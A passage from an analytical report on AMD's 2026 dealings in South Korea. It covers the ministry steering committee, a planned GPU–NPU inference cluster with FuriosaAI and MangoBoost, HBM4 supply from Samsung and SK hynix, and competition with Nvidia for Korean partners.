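In August, AMD and the ministry scheduled the steering committee's first meeting online for late September and another in person for November. ETNews reports that the committee met at a Seoul hotel on 4 November, during AMD's first Advancing AI event in the city, and that the two sides plan to meet regularly. Strier represented AMD, and Lee Do-kyu, who heads the ministry's ICT policy office, represented the government.

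AMD signed the MOU with FuriosaAI and MangoBoost at the same event. In the ZDNet Korea article *AMD, 망고부스트·퓨리오사AI와 이기종 AI 인프라 추진*, 권 (2026) calls it the first project to combine AMD's EPYC CPUs and Instinct GPUs with a Korean NPU. AMD will contribute those chips, FuriosaAI its RNGD cards, and MangoBoost its BoostX DPUs and the software to tune the system. Strier called the result a "reference" cluster and said AMD would announce more Korean projects later. He said AMD had promised in July to build Korean technology into its own platforms as well as bring its technology to Korea.

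FuriosaAI was the obvious NPU maker to start with because its cards are in volume production and the server it sells already contains AMD CPUs. But the partners gave first place to the Korean company that least needs an introduction to customers. HyperAccel's Bertha might suit decode better and has far fewer customers.

The partners did not name the GPU model, and they did not say how many chips of each kind they would install or who would pay. 권 of ZDNet Korea writes that FuriosaAI will "supply" its cards, which could mean a sale, a loan or a gift.

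### MangoBoost and its megawatt in Gangnam

iNews24 reported that the partners are considering MangoBoost's facilities in Seoul for the cluster. MangoBoost is installing AMD GPUs near Dosan Park in the city's Gangnam district, where it rents space and equipment in an existing data centre with one megawatt of power. ZDNet Korea reported on 12 October that the company was adding several hundred GPUs in stages, had opened part of the site to customers and expected to finish in the first quarter of 2027. That would be just in time for a cluster in the spring.

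A megawatt is small for an AI data centre. AMD's MI355X GPU is rated at 1,400 watts, so a server with eight of them needs perhaps 15 kilowatts, including its CPUs, fans and network cards. A megawatt would run about 65 such servers, or some 500 GPUs, not counting the power needed for cooling. Ten RNGD servers at 3 kilowatts each would use only 3% of the site's power, so MangoBoost could power a test fairly easily. The company talks of later sites of 5 megawatts and then 100 or more.

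Researchers from Seoul National University founded MangoBoost in 2022, and it has worked with AMD for about three years. Until recently it mostly sold technology to server makers and cloud companies. On 12 October it began selling inference directly, through a service called Mango Inference. Customers' programs send requests over the internet, and customers pay by use, without renting or managing a GPU. MangoBoost runs models with openly available weights and stresses that data can stay in Korea, which matters to banks and the military. For now it also rents GPUs from other cloud companies to meet demand.

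MangoBoost's chief executive, Kim Jang-woo, argues that AMD's GPUs are inexpensive for their capability but need good networking and software to achieve it. The company's LLMBoost program tunes both the GPU's calculations and the path data takes from storage to the GPU. Kim said the partnership with AMD also gives his company a steady supply of GPUs and memory, an advantage for a start-up during a shortage.

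MangoBoost says its prices are at least 20% below those of the main high-performance inference services. It didn't name those services, and a new service may set prices below its costs to win customers, so the claim is weak evidence of the system's efficiency.

MangoBoost took part in a partner entry to MLPerf Inference 5.0 that ran one model over several servers of AMD GPUs. It later combined three generations of GPU, the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X, at sites in Korea and the United States. ZDNet Korea calls this second test "InferenceX 6.0", probably a slip for MLPerf Inference 6.0. Sharing work among different GPUs at distant sites is good practice for running a mixed cluster. But all of the accelerators were AMD GPUs, and a system spread over that distance very likely processed each request entirely at one site. Neither entry tested handing a half-finished request from a GPU to an NPU,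 which is a different task.

### What the DPU would do

The partners have not published a design. If they do prefill on AMD's GPUs and decode on RNGD, the online shop's request, with its 10,000-token prompt, might pass through the cluster like this:

1. The customer's question arrives as encrypted packets. The DPU puts them in order, decrypts them and hands the text to the CPU, which adds the order details and picks a GPU server.
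2. If the customer has asked something before, a storage server may still hold the KV cache from that conversation. The DPU fetches the cache and writes it directly into the GPU's memory. The GPU then has to process only the new part of the prompt.
3. The GPU starts prefill. Each time it finishes one of the model's 80 layers, the DPU reads that layer's keys and values, about 41 megabytes, and sends them off while the GPU works on the next layer.
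4. A second DPU, in the RNGD server, receives the packets, asks for any that went missing and writes the data into the NPU's memory.
5. When the last layer has arrived, the DPU signals the scheduling software, and RNGD begins to decode.
6. The CPU turns the new tokens into text. The DPU encrypts the text and sends it to the customer.

Sending the cache layer by layer avoids most of the delay. If prefill takes 1.4 seconds, the GPU spends about 17 milliseconds on each layer, while a 400-gigabit link can move the layer's data in less than one millisecond. The customer would wait only for the last layer to arrive, instead of the 66 milliseconds it takes to send the whole cache at the end.

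The fourth step is the hardest, because it depends on FuriosaAI's driver and on rearranging the cache for RNGD. Without direct access to the card's memory, the data has to go through the server's main memory first. Copying 3.3 GB from there to the cards over one PCIe 5.0 connection would add about 50 milliseconds if it happened all at once.

Ordinary high-end network cards, including AMD's, can also move data directly between the memories of two accelerators. AMD also sells its own DPUs, from Pensando, a company it bought in 2022. The case for MangoBoost's chip therefore depends on the other work, such as storage and encryption, or on moving the cache faster than those products can. The partners could compare them by running the cluster once with BoostX and once with AMD's own cards.

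### What the cluster would have to measure

Running a query across all four kinds of chip would prove that the software works. A data-centre operator deciding whether to buy the same system would also need to know how its cost and electricity use per token compare with those of a GPU-only system of the same price.

The comparison needs fixed limits on response time because any operator can raise output by using bigger batches, which make each customer wait longer. The partners could require, say, the first token within two seconds and at least 30 tokens a second after that. They would then increase the number of requests on each system until one in ten requests missed the limits, much as the researchers in Daejeon did.

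The two systems also have to cost the same. Suppose one GPU server can handle 100 requests a minute within the limits, and adding two RNGD servers raises this to 140. If the two RNGD servers together cost half as much as the GPU server, spending the same money on more GPUs would have raised it further, to about 150. The partners would have to use the prices a customer pays, including the DPUs and network switches, not the prices FuriosaAI and AMD charge each other for a showcase.

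Cost and electricity use need separate figures because a system can do better on one and worse on the other. On SemiAnalysis's figures for the model GLM 5.3, AMD's MI355X uses about 0.06 kilowatt-hours per million tokens at the lowest of the three speeds. At an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 0.6 cents, about a seventh of the total cost of 4.3 cents, so cutting electricity use by 30% would make the tokens only about 4% cheaper. An operator with a fixed power supply would gain much more from the same saving. MangoBoost could produce 43% more tokens from the same megawatt, if it could afford the extra chips.

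Real requests matter because the benefit of splitting depends heavily on the traffic. With its customers' permission, MangoBoost could record the timing and length of requests to Mango Inference for a week and replay them on both systems. It could also try the simpler arrangement of sending some whole requests to GPUs and others to RNGD. If this worked nearly as well, few operators would bother splitting each request.

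The partners have so far promised less than this:

| Part of an informative test | What the partners had announced by 4 November |
|---|---|
| Different chips working as one system | Yes |
| Real work | Performance on "real AI tasks", but not whose or which |
| Energy per token | "Efficiency", without a unit |
| Cost per token | Nothing |
| Fixed response time | Nothing |
| Comparison with GPUs of equal cost | Nothing |

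An MOU is an early document, and the details may come later. However, all three companies sell something in the cluster, and an unfavourable comparison would embarrass them. The ministry could require a comparison test, run by an institute with no commercial interest in the result, as a condition of public funding for later projects.

### Why the ministry wants a reference

At the November event, Ryu focused on running costs, as inference demand and electricity bills rise together. Bae had made a related argument in August, when he called the shift from training to inference a new opportunity for Korean NPU companies because they are strong in efficient inference, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Partners with AMD to Build AI Computing Ecosystem... Fostering Korean NPUs*. The government also wants to depend less on a single foreign supplier, in practice Nvidia. Buying from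 AMD would give it a second foreign supplier, and adding a Korean chip would keep some of the money in South Korea.

The ministry's more immediate worry is that Korean chips lack reference customers. Before buying an NPU, a bank or cloud company wants to see a similar company running one at scale, with few failures and at a known cost. A start-up can't show that until someone has bought its chip. Bae therefore promised more help with "full-stack" demonstrations, which include the chip, model, software and finished service, so that Korean NPUs can quickly build a record in data centres.

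Under the August plan, public research institutes would test the combined systems first, and AMD and its partners would take the successful ones abroad. Money Today calls this a "diamond strategy", apparently after its four kinds of participant: the ministry, AMD, the NPU makers and the companies that join the chips together. Moon Kyung-seon, a senior executive at AMD Korea, said AMD had not worked on such a system with NPUs from any other country outside the United States.

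The plan fits the problem. A foreign buyer may trust a design more with AMD's name on it, and a public institute can take a risk that a bank won't. FuriosaAI has a smaller gap to fill because it already has well-known Korean customers such as LG and Samsung SDS, but it lacks a large customer abroad and a published example of RNGD sharing work with GPUs. A successful cluster in Gangnam would provide that example and might help it win a large customer abroad.

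From 2027 the ministry will also run a programme whose name translates roughly as "K-AI semiconductor full-stack reference support". Ryu announced it on 4 November without giving a budget. The ministry's AI budget for 2027 is 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion), 85% more than in 2026, according to 장 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*. But that also covers GPUs, data, Korean AI models, the spread of AI in industry and AI services for the public, so the reference programme could be a tiny part of it.

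Most government support has gone to making chips rather than buying them. The industry ministry runs a separate programme for AI chips in cars, home appliances, robots and drones, which is closer to the business of DEEPX and Mobilint than to AMD's data centres. According to 박 (2026), in *정부, 국산 AI반도체 개발 속도…삼성 2나노 공정 지원*, the programme will cost 800.2 billion won (about $600 million) up to 2030, for eight chips. Samsung's foundry will reserve capacity for 21 prototype runs in 2027, three of them on its 2-nanometre process. The government will pay about 511 billion won, and the participating companies will pay the rest. TechNews' *韓國拍板 8 千億韓圜車載 AI 晶片計畫，預算縮水業界憂商用前景* (2026) reports that the final budget was about 200 billion won smaller than planned and that people in the industry worried the chips might not sell.

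The industry ministry has tried to deal with this by involving buyers from the start. Carmakers and appliance companies specify what they need and test the chips in their own products. The science ministry's nearest equivalent is a set of performance tests called K-Perf, which it is improving, and a planned technical support centre, according to *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 완성 위한 핵심 기반 마련"…'K-AI 반도체' 확산 주력* (윤, 2026). Independent tests would be especially useful for NPUs because the makers publish most of the performance figures. In June, Bae's ministry presented export contracts worth $30 million as an achievement (윤, 2026), an amount AMD's data-centre business takes in about every eight hours.

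김 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* that, after the National Assembly voted on the 2027 budget on 2 December, people from industry and universities argued that the state should now also create early demand for Korean AI products. They have a point, because a start-up with a subsidised prototype still lacks the reference that its next customer will ask for. An order from a government data centre would provide both that reference and revenue.

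### Follow-up without orders

Participants at the August roundtable urged AMD and the ministry to choose joint projects and act on them without delay if the July agreement was to produce anything. They were evidently aware that companies and governments often sign MOUs at summits and then let them lapse. Lee Min-woo, an industry ministry official, set a stricter standard in November. Speaking about the chip programme for cars and appliances, he said that partnership in the chip industry has to be proved by products that use the jointly developed technology, and that a promise to cooperate is not enough.

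By the first standard AMD and the ministry have done fairly well. Their plans have become more specific every month, which is unusual for a stalled MOU. Within four weeks of the July signing they had a plan with dates. The steering committee met in November, as scheduled, and the plan for the combined system now includes two Korean suppliers, a city and a season. AMD also announced a research challenge on robots that can predict people's movements and work safely beside them, which follows from the July plans for physical AI.

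By Lee's standard, there is very little yet. The cluster is based on a second MOU, and no customer has ordered a system like it. The visible purchases are of AMD's GPUs, which MangoBoost is installing at its site and Upstage agreed in March to install too. An early sign of change would be AMD or MangoBoost buying the RNGD cards for the spring cluster at a normal price, which would give FuriosaAI a sale through the partnership. If FuriosaAI lends the cards instead, it will still be paying to promote its own product.

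## Memory and chip manufacturing from Samsung and SK hynix

AMD's Helios racks require HBM but not Korean NPUs. Su said at AMD Gamer Day that AMD has no choice but to depend on the Korean supply chain, according to Herald Economy. Her talks with Samsung and SK hynix were therefore about parts for a product AMD had already begun shipping.

### How HBM gets onto a GPU

An HBM stack is made of DRAM chips, the kind of memory that phones, PCs and servers use. The memory maker etches thousands of holes through each chip, fills them with copper and grinds the chip thinner than a human hair. It then bonds about a dozen chips on top of one another, so that data can travel vertically through the copper.

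The base die at the bottom of each stack is a logic chip that passes data between the memory above it and the processor beside it. Memory makers used to produce base dies on their own memory lines. For HBM4, foundries increasingly make them, so each stack now needs capacity at both a memory factory and a foundry (Sean, 2026, *HBM Base Die, Explained*). Samsung uses a 4-nanometre process for its HBM4 base dies, and SK hynix gets its base dies from TSMC. SK hynix is reportedly considering Intel as a second source, and Samsung will reportedly use TSMC alongside its own foundry (Hsiao, 2026, *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*).

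A packaging plant then mounts the finished stacks next to the GPU's silicon, on a thin layer of wiring too dense for an ordinary circuit board. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as a stack of the previous generation, HBM3E. An ordinary server memory module has 64. According to AMD's white paper on the MI455X, the GPU has 12 stacks and uses CoWoS-L, one of TSMC's packaging methods. Each stack supplies about 1.9 terabytes a second, while the server CPU beside the GPU gets at most 1.6 terabytes a second from its 16 memory modules combined.

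Losses compound with each layer added to a memory stack. If 99% of the bonds between layers succeed, about 89% of 12-layer stacks have no fault. At 98%, the share falls to 78%. Manufacturers include spare connections to repair some faults, but a bad layer can still ruin the whole stack. A fault that appears after packaging can also waste the GPU silicon, which costs far more. Making a stack takes several months from blank wafer to final test, and building a new factory takes years, so suppliers can't respond quickly when demand jumps.

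### The memory in one Helios rack

AMD lists 432 GB of HBM4 for each MI455X and 72 of these GPUs in each rack, which comes to 31,104 GB, or about 31.1 TB, per rack. Tom's Hardware gives the same total and compares it with 20.7 TB in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. The table assumes that each 36 GB stack has 12 memory chips of 3 GB, the usual configuration.

| | One MI455X | One Helios rack |
|---|---|---|
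| HBM4 stacks | 12 | 864 |
| HBM4 capacity | 432 GB | 31.1 TB |
| Memory chips in those stacks | 144 | 10,368 |
| Combined read speed | 23.3 TB/s | about 1,680 TB/s |

The rack's 18 server CPUs have another 18 TB or so of DDR5, the ordinary kind of server memory.

AMD has raised the MI455X's memory read speed from the 19.6 TB/s it gave in January. One MI455X now reads as fast as 15 or 16 of FuriosaAI's RNGD cards, up from 13. The upper limit for a single customer using the online shop's assistant rises from 267 to about 318 tokens a second.

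AMD reaches that speed with each of the MI455X's memory connections carrying about 7.6 gigabits a second, well below the maximum of 13 that Samsung advertises for its HBM4. Nvidia's Rubin GPU reads 22 TB/s from 288 GB. If its stacks are also 36 GB each, it has eight, and each connection must carry about 10.7 gigabits a second. AMD therefore needs 50% more stacks per GPU than Nvidia but can probably accept slower ones that Nvidia would reject. This should make it easier for both Korean suppliers to meet AMD's requirements, although it doesn't reduce the number of wafers AMD needs.

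Each MI455X needs 12 memory stacks, so a shortfall of 12,000 stacks would mean 1,000 fewer GPUs, enough for about 14 racks. The previous GPU, the MI355X, used eight stacks, so AMD would need 50% more stacks to sell the same number of GPUs.

AMD plans to sell far more AI systems. *AAI 2026*, its July announcement, includes a plan to install up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X systems for Anthropic. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, mentions roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD installations planned for 2027 across all customers. If all of these used Helios racks drawing 250 kilowatts each, including their share of the cooling, they would require 12,000 racks and about 10.4 million HBM4 stacks. The power figure is an assumption, so the total could easily be off by a third, but it helps explain why Su wants to plan supply several years ahead.

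AMD began volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter, shortly before Su came to Seoul. On 3 November, she told analysts that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online. Meta was still testing early systems, according to a Reuters report cited in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026). Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and other server makers began selling the racks.

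HBM supply limits how many racks AMD can ship, but another constraint may limit shipments more. When an analyst on the same call asked Su whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components, she said AMD was working to secure wafers, substrates (the boards inside a chip package), advanced packaging and memory, but did not say which was scarcest. In July, Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had reported trouble with the connections inside the Helios rack, a problem that extra memory would not fix.

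### The March memorandum with Samsung

Su and Jun Young-hyun signed the MOU on 18 March at Samsung's chip complex in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Samsung (2026) and AMD published the same account of it. The companies would "align on primary HBM4 supply" for the MI455X, work together on DDR5 for Helios and for AMD's new server CPU, code-named Venice, and discuss whether Samsung's foundry might make future AMD products.

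Korean newspapers reported that, straight after the signing, AMD named Samsung its priority supplier of HBM4 for the MI455X (윤 and 임, 2026, *AMD 리사 수, 삼성전자-SK하이닉스 반도체 수장 만나..AI 협력 행보 강화*; Herald Economy). The English wording is looser, since two companies can "align" on supply without either promising anything, and "primary" leaves room for another supplier. The joint statement gives no quantity, price or delivery date.

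Even so, this MOU was firmer than most because it extended an existing supply relationship to the next generation of memory. Samsung was already AMD's main supplier of HBM3E for the MI350X and MI355X. AMD was shipping GPUs with HBM4 within about six months. The agreements with the ministry and FuriosaAI are not backed by comparable sales.

AMD's version ends with a legal warning to investors. The risks it lists include AMD's reliance on other companies for memory and the possibility that outside manufacturers won't make enough of its products on time. American companies attach such warnings to most announcements, but these two risks describe AMD's position well.

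Jun used the occasion to promote what he called Samsung's "turnkey capabilities", meaning that one company can supply the memory, manufacture the processor and package them together. SK hynix can't offer that because it has no foundry for advanced processors. To accept the full offer, AMD would have to move some of its most important work away from TSMC.

### What Su said about supply in October

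Su told reporters that memory supply was very tight, according to 권 of ZDNet Korea. AMD had asked its suppliers to expand capacity as fast as they could and was working with large customers to use memory more efficiently. One way is to store KV caches in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 would cut the cache for the shop's 10,000-token prompt from 3.3 GB to about 1.6 GB, so the same GPU could serve nearly twice as many customers if the answers stayed good enough.

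She also said that the MI455X and Helios both use HBM4 and that AMD was getting great support from Samsung and SK hynix, according to iNews24. She said the HBM partnerships would continue over several generations. According to ZDNet Korea, she credited both companies with helping to develop and ship the new systems.

SK hynix therefore probably already supplies some of AMD's HBM4. Two newspapers were less certain that day. Herald Economy asked whether AMD and SK hynix would form a new partnership covering HBM4, and 윤 and 임 described wider cooperation as a possibility. Both reports were published during or just after the meetings, and they may have meant a formal agreement like Samsung's. Su did not say how AMD divides its purchases between Samsung and SK hynix, and she announced no contract with either.

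AMD and SK hynix developed the first version of HBM together and completed it in 2014. AMD used it the following year in a gaming graphics card, the Radeon R9 Fury X. SK hynix now sells a large share of its HBM to Nvidia, while Samsung has been looking for business from AMD and others. 권 and 황 give this as a reason why Su spent longer at Samsung than with SK hynix's Kwak Noh-jung. The difference may not mean much, since the Samsung meeting was a dinner and the one with Kwak had to fit in before a gaming event.

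Judging by who attended, AMD's October talks with Samsung were probably mostly about memory, although Su said on arrival that they would discuss a "broader partnership". The two executives who met her in the lobby run memory marketing and Samsung's American chip business. The head of the foundry division, whom she had met in March, did not attend the October dinner.

AMD does not publish what it pays for HBM, but expensive memory is hurting its PC business. Su told analysts in November that PC sales to customers had slowed late in the third quarter because memory and other components cost more. AMD is planning for the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by at least 10% in 2027. Memory makers produce HBM, DDR5 and laptop LPDDR from the same kind of wafers, and HBM uses considerably more wafer area per gigabyte. AMD's demand for Helios memory therefore adds slightly to the shortage that is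 holding back Ryzen processor sales.

### Whether Samsung will make AMD's processors

The foundry proposal has advanced little since March. When reporters asked about it on 7 October, Su called Samsung a great partner in many areas and said AMD was still looking at opportunities in foundry and elsewhere. Asked again after the dinner, she described a very broad partnership without giving details. *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*, published the next day by Tom's Hardware, relays a report that Samsung hopes to turn its memory sales to AMD into orders to make processors.

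The most specific prediction comes from Son In-jun, an analyst at the Korean brokerage Eugene Investment. At a seminar on 6 October, he presented a timetable that adds AMD's gaming GPUs and its laptop and server CPUs to Samsung's 2-nanometre process in the first half of 2028. He reasoned that TSMC can no longer meet all the demand for its most advanced processes. 권 and 황 make clear that this is a forecast and that AMD has placed no such order. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production* also gives 2028, so Son may have drawn on similar industry talk.

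His choice of products makes sense. AMD would have to redesign a chip for Samsung's process, because its transistors and design rules differ from TSMC's, and then rely on Samsung to produce enough working chips. A gaming GPU is less risky to move than the MI455X, which TSMC both manufactures and packages with its HBM. Moving gaming and PC chips to Samsung could also free TSMC capacity for the more profitable data-centre products.

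Samsung's foundry has been winning customers this way. *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon* (Chen, 2026), an analysis of Samsung's second-quarter results, describes the foundry as taking overflow demand from a market that has run out of advanced capacity. *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint* (Chen, 2026) reports a 2-nanometre order from the Taiwanese chip designer Faraday. Samsung has nothing as definite from AMD.

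On 3 November, South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, citing industry sources, reported that Samsung would make HBM base dies for AMD at its second plant in Taylor, Texas, and that AMD would take most of the plant's planned output. *Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies* (Wang, 2026) notes that Samsung had not confirmed the order. *Samsung Foundry fecha acordo com AMD para produzir base de chips HBM* (TecStudio, 2026), a second-hand account, treats the deal as closed. It reports that Samsung would install equipment in February 2029 and begin production on its 2-nanometre process in 2030, then ship the base dies to Korea, where it would stack memory on them.

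If the report is right, the dies would go into memory that AMD buys from Samsung anyway. TSMC could still make all of AMD's CPUs and GPUs. The dates also rule out any effect on the MI455X.

The claim that AMD would take most of the plant's output is harder to believe. Base dies are small, and if one wafer yields about 400 good ones, the 10.4 million stacks in the 3-gigawatt estimate would need 26,000 wafers a year, or about 2,200 a month. A large chip plant handles tens of thousands a month. AMD's purchases would have to grow roughly tenfold by 2030 to fill it, unless Samsung starts with a small part of the building or AMD also orders processors there. The two accounts also disagree about Nvidia. Wang includes it among the plant's expected customers, while TecStudio says Nvidia prefers TSMC for its base dies.

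### What is left for the NPU makers

Korean NPU makers depend on many of the same factories as AMD, though not always for the same parts.

| Chip | Memory | Process | Where it may compete with AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI's RNGD | HBM3 | TSMC, 5 nm | Factory space for HBM |
| FuriosaAI's planned third chip | HBM4 or HBM4E | 2 nm | HBM4 and 2-nanometre wafers |
| Rebellions' Rebel100 | HBM3E | Samsung, 4 nm | HBM3E for the MI355X |
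| HyperAccel's Bertha | LPDDR | Samsung, 4 nm | Wafers for Samsung's HBM4 base dies |
| DEEPX's DX-M1 | LPDDR | Samsung, 5 nm | Ordinary DRAM |

FuriosaAI is far too small to affect AMD's memory supply. The 40,000 RNGD cards it plans for 2027 would need about 1.9 petabytes of HBM, as much as 62 Helios racks use, or half a percent of the racks in the 3-gigawatt estimate. AMD's demand could, however, threaten FuriosaAI's supply. RNGD's memory is two generations behind HBM4, and a memory maker short of factory space has an obvious reason to convert old lines for its largest customers. FuriosaAI could protect itself by buying stock early, and the $620 million it raised in October would help pay for it.

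Rebellions faces more direct competition because AMD still sells the MI355X, which uses the same generation of memory as Rebel100 and twice as much of it per chip.

HyperAccel's Bertha needs no HBM, but it may still have to compete with AMD's memory orders for capacity at Samsung's foundry. If Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on the same crowded 4-nanometre line as Bertha, each extra stack it sells to AMD leaves slightly less capacity for HyperAccel. Samsung may well prefer to make the base dies, since each one lets it sell a whole stack of memory too.

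DEEPX and Mobilint need only a few gigabytes of LPDDR per module, so they are more likely to face higher prices than to run out. Higher prices can still matter a good deal for a cheap camera or factory controller, because memory makes up a larger share of its total cost than it does in a server full of GPUs.

FuriosaAI's third chip would put it in its most direct competition with AMD for supplies, because it would need the newest memory and some of the scarcest wafers while AMD is buying millions of memory stacks. Broadcom, FuriosaAI's partner on that chip, buys far more from foundries and memory makers than any Korean start-up, so its help with supply could be as valuable as its engineering.

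## Competition with Nvidia for Korean partners

On 9 November, five days after AMD signed its MOU with FuriosaAI and MangoBoost, Nvidia signed one in Seoul with Rebellions and SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator. Both groups plan to combine American GPUs with a Korean NPU. AMD is therefore competing for Korean partners with a far larger company that Korea already relies on for most of its AI computing.

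### The size of the gap

AMD had revenue of $13.377 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $8.546 billion from data centres, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue as $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres.

| | AMD | Nvidia | Nvidia's figure divided by AMD's |
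|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.4 billion | $115.8 billion | 8.7 |
| Data-centre revenue | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion | 12.6 |
| Growth of data-centre revenue in a year | 97% | 110% | |
| Net profit | $2.4 billion | $65.3 billion | 27 |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $17 billion | $130 billion | 7.6 |

AMD's quarter ended on 26 September, according to ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка AMD в ЦОД-сегменте взлетела вдвое* (2026), and Nvidia's ended about four weeks later, on 25 October. Nvidia's revenue was growing by 20% a quarter, so four extra weeks of growth would add about 6%. Without that growth, Nvidia's revenue would still be about eight times AMD's.

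The data-centre figures also cover different products. AMD's figure includes its EPYC server CPUs, and Kovar reports that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in a year. AMD doesn't report its GPU sales separately. If GPUs made up half of AMD's data-centre sales, Nvidia's data-centre business would be about 25 times as large as AMD's GPU business, although Nvidia's figure includes some CPUs and a lot of network equipment.

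Nvidia's data-centre business grew faster than AMD's over the past year, widening the gap between them. The gap may now narrow a little. AMD expects its total revenue to rise by 27% in the fourth quarter as it ships more Helios racks, while Nvidia expects a 12% rise in a quarter with an extra week.

### What Nvidia has promised Korea

In October 2025 the Korean government and several large companies announced that they would bring in more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. 안 and 최 (2026), in *젠슨 황 사퇴에 韓 정부도 긴급 대응⋯GPU·AI 협력 영향 점검 [종합]*, report that at least 50,000 are for the government and the other 210,000 are for Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and Naver Cloud. Nam (2026), in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, gives 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, which leaves about 60,000 for Naver Cloud.

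The government has received only part of its share. On 13 November Bae, the science minister, said it had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs it is buying directly and expected the other 14,000 by early 2027 (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속*). It is getting another 15,000 through the National AI Computing Center. Bae counted in units of one B200's computing power, so the number of physical chips may differ. His figures don't cover the companies' GPUs, which make up four fifths of the total.

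AMD has nothing similar in Korea. It plans to install one Helios system there in 2027, and MangoBoost is adding several hundred AMD GPUs in Gangnam.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent 5 to 9 June in Korea. He met the heads of the big industrial groups, officials, academics, game companies and start-ups, according to 정 (2026), in *닷새간 한국 누빈 젠슨 황, 한국 떠나기 전 마지막 일정은 '이곳'*. Su spent one day there in October. Huang told reporters that his "big gift" to Korea was four new lines of business: the Vera Rubin system, a server CPU, a chip for AI PCs and one for self-driving cars (박 (2026), in *엔비디아 “4가지 큰 선물”…한국 AI센터 서울 유력*). All four need memory, so the gift was probably meant mostly for Samsung and SK hynix. Bae said Nvidia had agreed to give Korea top priority for Vera Rubin, according to 안 (2026), in *'러브샷' 의기투합 배경훈-젠슨 황…"한국 AI 기회 잡아야" [종합]*.

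Nvidia also plans an AI technology centre in Korea, and 박 reported in June that Seoul was the likely site. AMD's research centre would probably compete with it for researchers.

Nvidia's memory purchases affect AMD more directly. Son In-jun, the Eugene Investment analyst, said that AMD had struggled to get enough HBM from SK hynix because SK hynix was concentrating on Nvidia, and that Samsung had supplied AMD instead. According to 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] 젠슨 황 이어 리사 수도 한국行…두 AI 거물이 찾는 것은*, Son's timetable for Samsung's 2-nanometre process also puts a chip from Groq, the start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed, in the same half of 2028 as the AMD chips. If Son is right about both, AMD will also compete with Nvidia for capacity at Samsung's foundry.

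Nvidia's commitments to all its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's stock-market filing. The total covers much more than memory, but it equals nearly six years of AMD's revenue at the rate AMD forecasts for the fourth quarter.

### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November after a controversy about his private life led to questions from the US Congress. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Three days before he resigned, reporters at Nvidia's AI Day in Seoul asked whether the controversy would delay the 260,000 GPUs. Nvidia's representatives replied that the question didn't concern the event (박, 권 and 안 (2026), *[현장] 젠슨 황 논란에도 엔비디아 AI 데이 '북적'…방한 취소 질문엔 '노코멘트'*).

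The morning after the resignation, Ryu, the vice minister who had met Su in October, called a meeting about GPU supply. Nvidia assured the ministry that the commitments were the company's, not Huang's personally, and that it would keep them. Nam reports that industry observers were less sure, because some of the commitments may have depended on Huang's verbal assurances.

That afternoon the National AI Strategy Committee, which President Lee chairs, held its own emergency meeting. It decided to look at ways to use a wider variety of computing resources, including Korean NPUs, according to 안 and 최. This helps AMD's case that Korea should have a second supplier. But the ministry found no disruption and didn't set up a task force, so the resignation alone is unlikely to bring AMD many orders.

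### NVLink Fusion and its price

NVLink is the network that joins the GPUs in an Nvidia rack. In 2025 Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their own processors to NVLink. Nvidia announced that Rebellions would use NVLink for the R200, its next NPU, and would build the system around MGX, Nvidia's standard rack design.

Rebellions has to build NVLink into the R200 when it designs the chip, because an adapter can't add it to a finished card. It also has to link the chips with Nvidia's switches and make its boards fit an MGX rack. In return, it gets access to Nvidia's suppliers and a rack whose power, cooling and wiring Nvidia has already worked out.

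In a Vera Rubin rack, NVLink can carry 1,800 GB a second to and from each GPU, about the same as the network inside Helios. If the R200 got the full speed, the online shop's 3.3 GB KV cache would cross in about 2 milliseconds, compared with 66 over a 400-gigabit network link. A simple split between prefill and decode would save less time than that, because a server can send most of the cache while prefill is still running. NVLink would help more if several R200s shared one large model, since they would have to exchange data dozens of times for every token.

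Even with NVLink, Rebellions has to match the number formats and the order of the data for the R200 to read the GPU's cache. FuriosaAI has to do the same with AMD.

Jesse Clayton, who markets AI infrastructure for Nvidia, said at the signing that making a chip is a small part of the job, and that system design, networking, racks and supply chains take an enormous amount of work. Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, said that trying to match Nvidia's connections, switches and racks would take three to four years and a lot of capital (안, 박 and 권 (2026), in *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)*). Both men were promoting the agreement, but AMD's experience supports them. AMD has far more engineers than Rebellions but still had to use Ethernet switches in Helios and had trouble making the rack's connections reliable.

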